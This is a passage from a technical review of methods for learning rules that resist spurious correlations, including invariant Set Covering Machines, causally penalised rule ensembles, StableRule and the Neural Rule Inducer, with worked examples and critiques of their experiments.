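One can picture a clause as a chain of checks. An example that fails the first literal leaves the chain there with the answer "no", and one that passes goes on to the next literal. Each of these exits is a *negative leaf*. Examples that pass every check end up in the *positive leaf*, with the answer "yes". The algorithm extends the chain as follows:

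1. For each candidate literal, collect the examples that it would reject. These would form the next negative leaf.
2. Test whether label and environment are independent among these examples, using a chi-squared test. If the p-value is not above a threshold α, which Godon and colleagues set at 0.05, exclude the literal from this round.
3. Add the remaining literal with the highest score, and set aside the examples it rejects. If no literal remains, stop.
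4. Test whether label and environment are independent among the examples that the clause still accepts, the positive leaf. If the p-value is above α, stop.
5. Otherwise return to step 1, unless no negative examples remain or the clause has reached its maximum length.
6. Optionally, prune the finished clause. For each feature in it, test whether label and environment are independent given the other features, and if they are, delete the literal that uses this feature.

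The tests work as intended on the colour-and-shape data, with 2,000 examples from each environment. Of the images that the literal "colour" would reject, 20% have a positive label in the first environment and 10% in the second. With 1,000 such images from each, a difference this large would almost never arise by chance, so the algorithm excludes colour despite its higher score. Shape enters the clause because 25% of the images it would reject are positive in both environments. The algorithm then stops, since 75% of the images that shape accepts are positive in both, and returns "shape", whereas the ordinary learner returned "colour".

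Pruning would spoil this result. Half the labels in each environment are positive, so label and environment are independent even without conditioning on shape, and step 6 would delete the only literal. The proof that pruning is safe requires each cause to vary with the environment, and in this example shape does not.

### Why the search stays cheap, and what it assumes

The leaf tests rely on the label being a single clause plus noise, because one false literal then makes the clause false, whatever the values of the other causes. Among examples where one of the causes is false, positives occur only through noise, at the same rate in every environment. The algorithm can therefore test one cause at a time without knowing the others. If a variable is instead an effect of the label and also depends on the environment, the share of positives in its leaf varies between environments.

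The running time is proportional to m·|R|·n, for m examples, |R| candidate literals and a maximum clause length of n. Twenty yes/no features give 40 literals, so learning a clause of up to ten literals takes at most 400 tests of negative leaves, whereas invariant causal prediction would examine 1,048,576 sets of features.

Godon and colleagues prove that if every leaf passes its test, the clause contains all the causes of the label and none of its effects. It may still contain irrelevant features, which is why they add pruning. The proof relies on four assumptions:

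- The features and the label follow a causal diagram without cycles, and two variables are independent in the data if no path in the diagram connects them.
- Conversely, two variables that a path connects are not independent by coincidence.
- The environment changes the features but does not act on the label directly.
- The label is one clause of its causes, plus noise. (A single chain of ORs also works, because its negation is a clause.)

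The last assumption excludes most DNF rules. Suppose the label is "(a AND b) OR c", and *c* is true for 10% of patients in one hospital and 30% in another, independently of *a*. Among the patients for whom *a* is false, 10% are positive in the first hospital and 30% in the second. Because these rates differ, the test excludes *a*, although *a* is a genuine cause. Godon and colleagues list decision trees and random forests as future work.

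The tests also accept the kind of feature that Deng and Jia describe. If a spurious literal matches the label perfectly in every training environment, its negative leaf contains no positives and its positive leaf contains only positives, so both leaves pass. Asthma could also have passed if every hospital had treated it the same way.

### The simulation

Godon and colleagues first tried the algorithm on artificial data that satisfy its assumptions. The data come from two environments with 10,000 examples each. The label is true when both of its two yes/no causes are true, except that noise flips it in 5% of cases. The first cause is true for 10% of examples in environment 0 and 50% in environment 1, and the second is true for 50% and 30%, respectively. A spurious feature copies the label with probability 0.95 and otherwise copies the environment's number, 0 or 1. The data also include one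 to seven irrelevant features, each set by a coin flip.

The spurious feature predicts the label better than the true rule does, as a short calculation shows. The true clause holds for 0.1 × 0.5 = 5% of examples in environment 0 and 0.5 × 0.3 = 15% in environment 1. After noise, the share of positive labels is

- environment 0: 0.05 × 0.95 + 0.95 × 0.05 = 9.5%
- environment 1: 0.15 × 0.95 + 0.85 × 0.05 = 18.5%.

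When the spurious feature copies the environment's number, it still matches the label by luck in 90.5% of cases in environment 0 and 18.5% in environment 1, or 54.5% on average. Its overall accuracy is therefore

0.95 + 0.05 × 0.545 ≈ 97.7%,

against 95% for the true rule. It is ahead in each environment separately as well, with 99.5% and 95.9%.

The table gives the number of runs, out of 100, in which each learner used the true causes and nothing else.

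| Learner | 1 irrelevant feature | 5 | 6 | 7 | 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set Covering Machine | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | – |
| Decision tree | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | – |
| Invariant causal prediction (non-linear version) | 96 | 97 | 9 | 0 | – |
| Invariant Causal Set Covering Machine | 96 | 97 | 96 | 96 | 94 |

Both ordinary learners failed in every run, although their rules were readable. The new algorithm succeeded in about 96 runs out of 100 with up to seven irrelevant features, and in 86 to 96 with 10 to 200. Some failures are expected because a test at the 5% level sometimes excludes a true cause. The algorithm retests an excluded literal in the next round on the remaining examples, so it may recover.

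Invariant causal prediction failed once there were six irrelevant features. Godon and colleagues suspect that its tests became too weak. To test a set of nine yes/no features, the method has to compare environments within each of 512 combinations, which leaves about 39 examples per combination. A weak test fails to reject sets that lack a true cause, so that cause is lost when the method intersects the remaining sets. The rule learner's tests compare whole leaves, so they keep more power.

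Even so, the success depends on plenty of data. Among the examples that the spurious literal would reject, about 48 of 9,100 in environment 0 are positive, and none of 7,700 in environment 1. This gives a chi-squared statistic of about 40, well above the 3.84 needed for exclusion. With 1,000 examples per environment, the expected statistic would be only about 4, and the test would fail to exclude the spurious feature roughly half the time.

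### Six real datasets

Godon and colleagues then compared their algorithm with the ordinary Set Covering Machine on six large tables of real data. For each table, an earlier study had listed the features that plausibly cause the label. Godon and colleagues defined two environments per table and allowed up to ten literals per clause. The errors below are averages over 20 random splits into training and test halves.

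| Label to predict | Environments differ in | Causal features | Error, ordinary | Error, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Receipt of food stamps | region | 137 of 239 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| High income | region | 66 of 232 | 0.27 | 0.32 |
| Student solves a problem | school | 20 of 26 | 0.07 | 0.11 |
| College completion rate | type of college | 11 of 118 | 0.08 | 0.11 |
| Diabetes readmission | hospital of first admission | 37 of 183 | 0.38 | 0.46 |
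| Use of health care | type of insurance | 120 of 3,595 | 0.27 | 0.34 |

At ten literals, the new algorithm found more causal features than the ordinary one on four datasets and about as many on a fifth. It beat random selection on four datasets, while the ordinary algorithm did so on two. The new algorithm's error was higher on five of the six datasets, by three to eight percentage points. Godon and colleagues expected some loss of accuracy, in line with earlier evidence that causal features alone predict less well.

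We cannot tell from these errors whether the causal features made the rules more robust. A random split puts the same mixture of environments in the training and test sets, so spurious features can help the ordinary learner in the test just as they did in training. A fair test would measure the error in an environment that neither learner had seen. The algorithm needs at least two environments for training, and Godon and colleagues defined only two, so none was left for testing.

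Large tables create another difficulty, because real features are rarely exactly stable and a chi-squared test on enough data detects very small differences. In a leaf with 400,000 examples, half of them positive and half from each environment, a gap of about 0.3 percentage points is significant at the 5% level. The training half of the income data has about 832,000 examples. The test may exclude nearly stable features along with badly unstable ones, which could account for part of the lost accuracy. A test that tolerated small differences might do better, but the theorem covers only exact independence.

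### Rule ensembles that use a causal graph

Training data often has no record of the environments it came from. *Beyond Discriminant Patterns* (Du, Ramamoorthy and colleagues, 2021, revised 2025) studies this case for ensembles of rules, using knowledge about causes in place of environment labels. Each rule votes yes or no, and the ensemble adds up the weighted votes. Boosting builds the ensemble over 100 rounds, each of which searches for a rule that helps with the examples the ensemble still gets wrong.

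They first show that ordinary rule ensembles fail. In their artificial data, the label influences some features directly and others through a hidden variable. The second environment changes how the label affects the hidden variable, so the features that depend on it are spurious. The first environment supplies 90% of the training data and the second supplies 10%. The table lists five rules from the resulting ensemble and the true positive rate of each, which is the share of positive examples it accepts.

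| Rule | In training | After the change |
|---|---|---|
| x7 ≤ −0.86 and x8 > −1.61 | 0.83 | 0.16 |
| x9 ≤ −0.41 and x6 ≤ −0.88 | 0.85 | 0.18 |
| x8 > 0.98 and x9 > 0.14 | 0.73 | 0.20 |
| x8 > −0.96 and x10 > −1.21 | 0.81 | 0.11 |
| x6 > −0.34 and x10 ≤ −1.21 | 0.79 | 0.13 |

None of these rules uses the stable features, x1 to x5. The rules are short and readable, but names such as "x7" would not make a reader suspicious. Du and colleagues also varied how informative each kind of feature was about the label. The ensembles tended to fail when the spurious features were more informative than the stable ones, which is the same condition that makes the learner choose colour over shape.

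Their first remedy is a penalty based on a causal graph, a diagram with an arrow from each cause to its effects. The user supplies the graph and names the variables that might change between environments. The algorithm divides the graph into groups of variables that share hidden causes. It treats a feature as stable if its group contains no changeable variable, or no effect of the label. Each feature *s* then gets a penalty β_s between 0 and 1, which is zero for stable features and otherwise depends on how informative the feature is compared with the stable ones. The search scores a rule that accepts *p* positive and *n* negative examples as

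(p + 1)/(p + n + 2) − λβ_s,

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. In the colour-and-shape example, the first term is 0.85 for colour and 0.75 for shape, so shape wins as soon as λβ for colour exceeds 0.1.

With this penalty, accuracy on the artificial data rose clearly in the changed environment. Five rules from the new ensemble had true positive rates of 0.56 to 0.80 in training and 0.50 to 0.71 in the test. Two of the five still contained a spurious feature, because the penalty discourages such features but does not ban them. The rules also wrongly accepted more negatives in the test (18–26%) than in training (8–19%).

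The graph penalty requires a lot of prior knowledge. Someone who can draw the graph and mark the changeable variables has nearly identified the spurious features already, and could almost delete them by hand. The experiment shows that a rule learner can make good use of a correct graph, but not how much an incorrect one would hurt.

A second penalty is for cases where no one can draw a useful graph, for example because each measured feature mixes stable and spurious information. The user instead groups examples that ought to receive the same treatment. The penalty is the variance of the loss within each group of examples that also share a label, averaged over the groups:

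C = E[Var(loss | Y, group)].

The score of a rule becomes (p + 1)/(p + n + 2) − λC. For Colored MNIST, Du and colleagues grouped the images by digit. Under the exponential loss they use, a first rule with a weight of 1 has a loss of e^−1 ≈ 0.37 for a correct vote and e ≈ 2.72 for a wrong one. The shape rule treats all sevens alike, so the variance of its loss within each group, C, is zero. The colour rule is right for 85% of the images in a group and wrong for 15%, so its variance is 0.85 × 0.15 × (2.72 − 0.37)² ≈ 0.70. The shape rule scores higher than the colour rule when λ exceeds about 0.14.

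Du and colleagues used λ = 1 and λ = 3 on the actual images and found the ensemble more robust at the higher value. An ordinary boosting classifier scored 50.0%, no better than guessing if the classes are balanced. But the digit in each image fully determines *shape*, so grouping the images by digit gives the learner the stable feature. In a second benchmark, where spurious features separate the classes by a wide margin that changes with each environment, Du and colleagues built the groups from the stable features. The penalty needs no environment labels, but in both tests it used information that practitioners would usually lack.

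The results on real data are less favourable. Du and colleagues compared their method with two others that they adapted to rule ensembles. GroupDRO, from the paper that introduced Waterbirds, uses group labels to optimise performance on the worst-performing group. JTT (Just Train Twice) needs no group labels for training. It trains once, then again with more weight on the examples it got wrong.

| Dataset | Groups differ in | Du and colleagues | GroupDRO | JTT |
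|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult income | race | 0.749 | **0.781** | 0.714 |
| Bank marketing | marital status | **0.853** | 0.850 | 0.850 |
| Customer churn | country | 0.749 | 0.751 | **0.772** |
| Credit card default | education | 0.715 | 0.690 | **0.725** |
| Intensive-care deaths | insurance | 0.769 | 0.789 | **0.811** |
| Hospital readmission | admission source | 0.621 | 0.638 | **0.642** |

Du and colleagues' method had the highest test accuracy on one dataset, by 0.3 percentage points, and the lowest on three. They call these results competitive. The comparison leaves out an ordinary rule ensemble, so it does not show whether the penalties helped on these data. They also do not report which graph or grouping they used for these data, although that choice determines what the penalties do. One of the top rules for intensive-care deaths combined high blood urea nitrogen with a code for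 marital status. Marital status may be a stable predictor of death, but a reader would want to question a feature like this.

### Reweighting in place of environment labels

StableRule, a method from Liu, He and colleagues (2025), in *Rule Learning for Knowledge Graph Reasoning under Agnostic Distribution Shift*, needs neither environment labels nor a causal graph. It learns rules over a knowledge graph, a database of facts that each link two things by a relation, such as "Anna works at the university". Its rules chain relations together:

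worksAt(x, z) AND isLocatedIn(z, y) → livesIn(x, y)

Liu and colleagues worry that the training facts may not match the questions asked later. If most training facts about employment concern journalists, the learner is trained on many chains about newspapers and few about coaches and teams. It may then misjudge the rules that matter for footballers.

In place of environment labels, StableRule assumes that only the mix of chains changes. The conditions of a rule may become more or less common, but the probability of the conclusion given the conditions stays fixed. Statisticians call this covariate shift. Under this assumption, the learner can try to remove misleading correlations by giving the training examples different weights:

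1. Sample chains from the graph by random walks, and record which relation, if any, directly links the two ends.
2. Turn the conditions of each sampled chain into a list of numbers with a neural network.
3. Choose weights for the samples that make these numbers as close to independent of one another as possible.
4. Train the network to predict the conclusion from the weighted samples, then repeat with a new batch.

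For two features *a* and *b*, the ideal weight of an example is P(a)P(b)/P(a, b), which makes rare combinations count for more. Suppose cows and camels are equally common, the animal alone determines the label, and the background matches the animal in 95% of photographs. Each matching photograph gets a weight of 0.53, and each exception gets 10. The background then predicts the label correctly for only half of the total weight, so the learner gains nothing by using it.

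The same weights fail on the colour-and-shape example. Weighting images by 0.74 when colour and shape agree and by 1.54 when they disagree makes the two features independent. But colour still predicts the label correctly for 80% of the total weight, while shape's accuracy falls from 75% to 65%. Colour carries information about the label that shape lacks, and no reweighting of this kind removes it. The covariate shift assumption is false here because the probability of the label given both features changes between environments. StableRule therefore protects against features that are merely correlated with the stable ones, but not against features with their own unstable link to the label.

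Liu and colleagues tested StableRule on six standard knowledge graphs. They divided each test set into five groups of roughly equal size, according to which chains connect each question to its answer. Their main measure is the mean reciprocal rank, the average of 1 divided by the correct answer's position in the model's list. StableRule beat the strongest earlier rule learner, NCRL, on all six graphs, by 1.2 to 2.4 percentage points. On FB15K-237, a graph of general facts, it scored 41.2% against NCRL's 38.8%.

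The five groups are equal in size and together make up the ordinary test set, so averaging over them mostly reproduces the ordinary score. These averages are therefore weak evidence about distribution shift. StableRule led by a similar margin on the undivided FB15K-237 test set, 41.5% to 39.3%. The standard deviation between groups is more informative. It was lower for StableRule than for NCRL on all six graphs (2.4 points against 3.8 on FB15K-237), but on four of them the difference was less than one point.

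Reweighting seems to cause the improvement. When Liu and colleagues removed it, the score on FB15K-237 fell to 38.9%, about the same as NCRL's. Their method's lead over NCRL also grew to between 3.1 and 4.6 points when the test questions concerned people and things absent from the training graph.

They also tried a shift they had not constructed themselves, by predicting who wrote scientific papers in five countries. One useful rule is that a paper's author is often also the author of a paper it cites. This chain connects 38% of the American paper-author pairs, and its frequency differs between countries. StableRule had the best results overall and varied least, but the methods consistently did worst on papers from China or France, where the typical chains differed most from the average.

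The learned rules also provide some direct evidence. NCRL learned a rule that infers a place's location starting from the place's academic advisor, though only people have academic advisors. StableRule's rules for the same question started from a neighbouring place. Liu and colleagues selected these examples by hand and did not count how many such rules each method produced.

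## The view that resistance can be trained: the Neural Rule Inducer

Environment labels, causal graphs and groupings have to come from someone who knows the data, and most tables lack them. Phua tries to do without such information by training the learner itself. The Neural Rule Inducer is a neural network that takes a table of labelled yes/no examples and outputs a DNF rule. Phua first trains it on about four million small artificial tasks, each containing planted spurious features, in the hope that it learns to leave such features out and will also do so on real tables.

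After this training, the network is an *in-context learner*, which means it learns a new task from examples in its input without changing its weights. Given a table of patients, for example, it returned the rule "glucose above the median AND age above the median → diabetes". Unlike the Set Covering Machine, which follows a procedure its designers wrote down, the Neural Rule Inducer follows whatever procedure lowered its errors in training. Any resistance to spurious features therefore has to come from the practice tasks or from the way Phua scored the rules.

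Such training still cannot teach the network to distinguish two situations that produce identical pooled data. The network receives the same input in both and returns the same rule, so it can learn at most which situation is more common among its practice tasks.

Other researchers pretrain similar learners. *MotherTree* (2026) describes a network that outputs a decision tree in one pass. *Towards Scalable Meta-Learning of near-optimal Interpretable Models via Synthetic Model Generations* (2025) generates practice tables for tree learners from structural causal models, which are sets of equations that compute each variable from its causes. The Neural Rule Inducer's predecessor, the model in *Variable Assignment Invariant Neural Networks for Learning Logic Programs* (Phua and Inoue, 2024), covered at most 18 yes/no variables and could not handle noisy or missing values, according to *Pretrain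 on Small Synthetic Data, Scale Large for Free* (Phua, 2026). The Neural Rule Inducer matters here because its practice tasks include spurious features by design.

### From a table to a rule

A network that must work on any table cannot rely on feature names, because "fever" has no counterpart in a table about mushrooms. Phua therefore describes each literal by 18 numbers, one of which is an empty slot. Nine record how often the literal is true, false and not missing among the positive examples, the negative examples and all examples. Others record how evenly the literal splits the examples, whether it is plain or negated, and how strongly it varies with the other literals. Phua assumes that a high truth rate within a class indicates that a literal is part of the rule, whatever the literal stands for.

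All 18 of these numbers summarise the pooled examples, and none compares one environment with another. In the colour-and-shape example, colour would have truth rates of 0.85 among positives and 0.15 among negatives, and shape would have 0.75 and 0.25.

Truth rates also leave out which examples a literal covers. Two literals can each be true for half the positives, but for different halves, and a rule with several clauses depends on this. So the network also turns each example into a list of numbers called a key:

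key = f(label) + g(literal values),

where f and g are small networks. Each literal then collects a weighted average of the keys, with larger weights for the keys that match its own description better. This operation is called *attention*. It gives the network access to the individual examples behind the averages.

The next part of the network has eight slots, each able to hold one clause. It fills them all at once, because the order of clauses in a DNF rule does not matter. Identical slots would tend to converge on the same clause, so the network rescales and shifts the literal descriptions differently for each slot. It then computes two kinds of gate, both between 0 and 1. The gate z_kj determines how far literal *j* belongs to clause *k*, and the gate w_k determines how far clause *k* belongs to the rule. If a clause would contain both a literal and its negation, the network drops the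 one with the lower score.

Gradient descent cannot improve a rule whose literals are simply in or out, because a small change in the weights usually leaves such a rule exactly as it was. In training, the network therefore evaluates a soft version of the rule. Let l_j be 1 if literal *j* is true in an example, 0 if it is false, and 0.5 if its value is missing. Then

C_k = Π_j (1 − z_kj(1 − l_j))

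is the truth value of clause *k*, and the prediction is

ŷ = 1 − Π_k (1 − w_k C_k).

A literal with a gate of 0 contributes a factor of 1, so it has no effect. A literal with a gate of 1 contributes its own truth value, so the clause fails if the literal is false. Suppose one slot has a clause gate of 0.95 and literal gates of 0.9 for *a*, 0.8 for *b* and 0.1 for a spurious feature *s*. All other gates are 0.

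| Example | Factor for a | Factor for b | Factor for s | Clause truth | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a and b true, s false | 1 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| a and s true, b false | 1 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.19 |
| all three false | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

If the example in the top row is positive, lowering the gate for *s* to zero raises the prediction from 0.86 to 0.95 and reduces the error. Gradient descent therefore adjusts the weights that produced the gate so as to lower it. If the example were negative, raising the gate would reduce the error. The soft rule thus lets the network adjust each literal's gate according to how well the literal fits the labels. To print a rule, the model keeps the clauses and literals whose gates exceed a threshold.

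### How Phua generates an episode

Each practice task is an *episode*, a complete small learning problem with its own features, examples and hidden rule. Phua's program generates one as follows:

1. Draw the number of variables N between 6 and 12 and the number of examples M between 24 and 48.
2. Draw a DNF rule of one to six clauses. Each clause contains one to four different variables, and a coin flip decides whether each of them is negated.
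3. Fill a table of M rows and N columns by flipping a coin for every entry.
4. Label each row by applying the rule.
5. Add three spurious features. In the first half of the rows, each of them is true with probability 0.3 for a positive example and 0.7 for a negative one. In the second half, swap these two probabilities.
6. Shuffle the rows.

The two halves act as two environments. A planted feature agrees with the label 30% of the time in one half and 70% in the other, and the network's input does not mark which half each row came from. The finished table has 9 to 15 columns, and the rule never uses the last three. The program can also delete some values or flip some labels to imitate imperfect data.

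Training consists of 500 steps of 8,192 episodes each. According to the model card, *Neural Rule Inducer (NRI)*, the network has about 8.9 million weights and training takes about two and a half minutes on one graphics card.

The episodes are small, so the planted pattern is noisy. In a table of 36 rows, a planted feature agrees with the label in about 5 of the 18 rows in one half and about 13 of the 18 in the other. For a feature set by coin flips, the gap between the halves would average zero, with a standard deviation of 3 rows. Even a learner that knew the halves and tested the gap at the usual 5% level would therefore miss roughly a third of the planted features. Unbalanced labels make this worse. A rule with a single clause of four literals is true for one row in 16, so a table of 24 rows has 1.5 positives on average, and about one such table in five has none.

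### A small episode by hand

The following episode has eight examples, three ordinary variables and one spurious feature *s*. The hidden rule is "a AND b".

| Half | a | b | c | s | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| first | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| first | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| first | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| first | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| second | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| second | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| second | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
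| second | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

In the first half, *s* agrees with the label in one row out of four, and in the second half it agrees in three out of four. Phua's program then shuffles the rows and withholds the column "Half". The network computes its statistics from what remains:

| Feature | True among positives | True among negatives | Agrees, first half | Agrees, second half | Agrees, all rows |
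|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 100% | 25% | 3 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 7 of 8 |
| b | 100% | 50% | 3 of 4 | 3 of 4 | 6 of 8 |
| c | 50% | 50% | 2 of 4 | 2 of 4 | 4 of 8 |
| s | 50% | 50% | 1 of 4 | 3 of 4 | 4 of 8 |

The network does not receive the two columns for the separate halves. Without them, the spurious feature *s* has the same truth rates as the irrelevant feature *c*. Both are easy to reject here, because "a AND b" is the only single clause that fits all eight rows. A learner can find that rule using only the fact that *a* and *b* go with the label and *c* and *s* do not.

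### Why the association reverses halfway

Phua's reason for the design is that a planted feature works for half of the examples and fails for the other half. The network should learn to recognise this inconsistency. Phua expects the attention over individual examples to help detect it, and an extra loss term, the necessity loss, to discourage the network from selecting such features. Over the whole table the swapped rates cancel:

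½ × 0.3 + ½ × 0.7 = 0.5

for positives, and the same for negatives. Phua concludes that a learner that goes by simple correlation cannot tell planted features from the features in the rule.

For most of the generated rules, however, a learner can discard the planted features by keeping only the literals that correlate with the label, without detecting any inconsistency. If the rule is a single clause, each of its literals is true for every positive example and, on average, for fewer than half of the negatives, even when the clause has four literals. The planted features are true for an average of 50% of the examples in both classes. The correlation is weaker in rules with several clauses and disappears in an exclusive-or. The network needs more than truth rates to find an exclusive-or, but it would need more even if the only other columns were coin flips.

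In the pooled table, the planted features behave much like three more irrelevant features, except that they are weakly associated with one another because all three reverse together. Learning to ignore irrelevant features is useful, but asthma and colour misled learners because they stayed associated with the label in the pooled data.

The practice tasks may even train the network to select a feature like colour. In a table of 36 rows, a planted feature agrees with the label 18 times on average, with a standard deviation of 2.7, so it almost never reaches the 31 or so agreements needed to look like colour. A literal with such high agreement in training is nearly always part of the hidden rule, so training favours selecting it. On the colour-and-shape data, the network would probably select colour over shape.

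The scoring does not correct this, because the network computes its gates from all the examples in an episode and Phua measures the resulting rule's error on those same examples. A rule that relied on a feature like colour would not be tested on examples in which the association had reversed. If Phua had planted features that agree with the label 80% and 90% of the time in the two halves, and had added noise to the stable features, this scoring would have rewarded the network for using the planted ones.

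Phua's later work also casts doubt on the role of attention. In this follow-up, Phua wanted a model whose rules do not depend on arbitrary choices, such as the order of the columns or whether a column records "fever" or "no fever". The part of each key that comes from the literal values depends on column order, and for tables wider than those in training, it also uses randomly set weights. Phua therefore switched that part off. Each key then contains only the label, so the attention cannot distinguish between positive examples or detect which of them a feature gets wrong.

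Switching off the literal values did not reduce accuracy much. Together with one other change to the network, it raised accuracy on the given examples from 77.2% to 87.7% in artificial tables with 128 variables. On 19 real datasets, the same two changes lowered mean accuracy from 70.2% to 68.6%, but three further changes raised it to 76.2%. Another component, which scores pairs of literals and uses the best pairs to start the clauses, may supply some of the lost information. Phua tested the original model on tables with added spurious features but reports no such test of the follow-up. If attention over examples protected the original model against these features, the follow-up may have removed that protection.

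### The counterfactual losses

Phua trains the network to minimize the sum of several losses. The main one measures how far the predictions are from the labels. Others keep all eight slots in use or push the gates towards 0 or 1. One group, which Phua calls counterfactual, is meant to separate the literals that the rule needs from those that only correlate with the label.

The *necessity loss* starts from the idea that changing a necessary literal should break the clause. For each positive example, it flips the literals that the network has selected, recomputes the truth of each clause, and penalises clauses that remain true:

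L_nec = E_{y=1}[Σ_k r_k C′_k].

Here C′_k is the truth of clause *k* after the flip, and the weight r_k is larger for clauses that were true before it.

However, a clause joins its literals with AND, so flipping any selected literal from true to false makes the clause false, whether the literal is stable or spurious. Suppose the hidden rule is "a AND b" and the network has wrongly selected "a AND b AND s", with a gate of 0.9 for each literal.

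| Positive example | Clause truth | After flipping a | After flipping s | After flipping all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a, b and s true | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.001 |
| a and b true, s false | 0.1 | 0.01 | 1 | 0.01 |

In the top row, flipping *s* breaks the clause as thoroughly as flipping *a* does, so the two are equally necessary as measured by the necessity loss.

In the bottom row, *s* is false, so flipping it repairs the clause and the loss is high. But this high loss does little to lower the gate for *s*, because once the flip has made *s* true, its factor is 1 whatever the gate. The gate affects the loss only slightly, through the weight r_k. In the top row, the clause truth after flipping *s* is 1 − z_s, so the loss falls as the gate rises. Gradient descent on the necessity loss therefore raises the gate for *s* when *s* is true and barely changes it when *s* is false.

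Phua's description could mean flipping the literals one at a time or all together. Flipping them together does not help, because the loss then slightly favours the clause with the extra literal *s*. Without *s*, the clause's truth value after the flip would be 0.01 in both rows. Adding *s* lowers it to 0.001 in the top row and does not change it in the bottom row.

The upward push does differ between literals, because it acts only on positive examples in which the literal is true. In this example, that means every positive for *a* and about half of them for a planted feature. This is again a difference in pooled truth rates, and it wrongly favours a feature like colour, which is true for more of the positives than shape is. The push can also disadvantage stable literals in rules with several clauses. If the rule is "(a AND b) OR (c AND d)", then *a* is false for two-sevenths of the positives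 on average.

The *spuriousness loss* deals with the literals that the network has left out. It flips them in positive examples and penalises any change in the prediction:

L_spur = E_{y=1}[|ŷ − ŷ′|],

where ŷ′ is the prediction after the flip. In the earlier worked clause, *s* had a gate of 0.1. Flipping it from false to true in the positive example moves the prediction from 0.86 to 0.95, for a loss of about 0.09. The loss reaches zero when the gate does.

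The printed rule omits every literal whose gate is below the threshold, while the soft rule still gives such literals a little influence. The spuriousness loss reduces this mismatch by pushing their gates towards zero, but it does not help decide which literals to omit. If the network wrongly gives the stable literal *b* a gate below the threshold, the loss pushes that gate towards zero too.

Phua adds two small terms to these losses, neither of which involves the halves. One discourages two clauses from covering the same positive example, and the other encourages the network to explain each positive example with more than one clause, so they partly work against each other.

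Neither counterfactual loss relabels the changed example using the hidden rule. Both flip a literal and compare the model's output with a fixed target or with its own earlier output. In an artificial episode the new label can be computed, because Phua's program wrote the rule. Take the example in which *a*, *b* and *s* are all true. After *s* flips, the hidden rule "a AND b" still gives a positive label, so "a AND b AND s" is wrong to predict a negative one. After *a* flips, both rules give a negative label. An ordinary prediction error on such relabelled examples would therefore penalise the use of *s* but not the use of *a*.

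Relabelling would use causal knowledge only during training, so the trained network could still be applied to a new table without it. This would not work in every case, because the network must choose its rule from the pooled table, and no training loss can make it distinguish features that look the same there.

### What the ablation can and cannot show

Phua ablated three losses, retraining the network without each one in turn to test its contribution. The scores are accuracies on real tables from the UCI repository, a public collection of datasets.

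| Training | Accuracy | Clauses per rule | Literals per clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| All losses | 74.8% ± 3.8 | 7.3 | 3.2 |
| Without the necessity loss | 74.1% ± 4.7 | 7.8 | 3.1 |
| Without the max-margin loss | 72.0% ± 2.4 | 7.7 | 3.2 |
| Without the slot-balance losses | 73.3% ± 3.7 | 7.0 | 3.0 |

The max-margin loss requires the best clause to be clearly true for positives and clearly false for negatives, and the slot-balance losses keep the model from relying on only a few slots. Removing either lowered accuracy more than removing the necessity loss, which lowered it by 0.7 points. That drop is far smaller than the spread of about four points, so it could easily be due to chance.

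Accuracy on these tables is also a poor measure of whether the necessity loss reduces the use of spurious features. Nobody has marked which features in the tables are spurious, and Phua measured accuracy on other rows of the same tables, so a model that used more spurious features could score higher. Phua reports that the network selected more spurious literals without the necessity loss, which would be the relevant evidence, but gives no count.

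None of these experiments removed the planted features from training, so they cannot show whether training on such features made the network more resistant, which is the central idea of the approach. A direct test would train three versions of the network, one with three planted features, one with three coin-flip columns and one with no added columns. It would then compare how often each version selects a feature whose association with the label later reverses. If the planted features act mainly as irrelevant ones, the first two versions should do about equally well. Each training run takes two and a half minutes, so the test would need little compute.

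## Planting spurious features in the training of other in-context learners

Other researchers have trained in-context learners on episodes that contain spurious features or several environments. Like the Neural Rule Inducer, these models learn from synthetic episodes, but they output predictions rather than rules, so the output doesn't show which features a model used. Each episode has a support set, whose labels the model receives, and a query set, whose labels it must predict. Phua, by contrast, scores each rule on the same examples that produced it. With a separate query set, the association between a planted feature and the label can differ between the support examples and the examples used for scoring.

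What a network can learn from training depends on whether the link between colour and the label changes from the support set to the queries. Training lowers the average error over all episodes, so it pushes the network towards the predictor that makes the fewest errors on the queries given only the network's input. That predictor uses colour if colour is the most accurate feature in the queries as well as in the support set. If colour agrees with the label in only half of the queries, a model that follows colour does no better than guessing.

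### Skewed support sets and balanced queries

Harutyunyan, Darbinyan and colleagues (2024), in *In-context Learning in Presence of Spurious Correlations*, applied this idea to Waterbirds, the bird photographs in which the background usually matches the type of bird. An existing image network converted each photograph into 768 numbers. They then trained a second network, with 80 million weights, on episodes built as follows:

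1. Draw 512 labelled photographs for the support set, half of them waterbirds. In each class, 10% of the birds appear on the wrong background.
2. Draw 512 other photographs as queries, with all four combinations of bird and background equally common.
3. Place one query after each support example, and prevent the network from using a query for anything except its own prediction. One episode then gives practice with support sets of every size up to 512.
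4. Shuffle the order of the 768 numbers, using the same new order for every photograph in the episode.
5. Adjust the network's weights to reduce its errors on the queries.

The shuffling in step 4 is necessary because without it every episode has the same task, so the network can store the difference between waterbirds and landbirds in its weights. A conventional in-context learner, which is trained on queries as skewed as its support set, did this. Its worst-group accuracy was 87.0% with four support examples and 84.8% with 512, so the extra examples did not help. With shuffling, its worst-group accuracy rose from 70.9% with four examples to 92.6% with 512.

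The background is only weakly represented in these 768 numbers. A simple linear classifier trained on 512 photographs identifies the bird about 95% of the time and the background only 65% of the time. Harutyunyan and colleagues therefore made a harder version, Waterbirds-severe. They added a fixed list of numbers to those of every photograph with one background and subtracted it from those of every photograph with the other. The list had the same vector length as an average photograph's numbers, and it made the background perfectly recognisable.

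The table gives worst-group accuracy with 512 support examples and shuffled numbers. CelebA is the set of portraits in which hair colour correlates with gender.

| Training and test data | Skewed queries in training | Balanced queries in training |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 92.6% | 92.0% |
| Waterbirds-severe | 77.5% | 90.2% |
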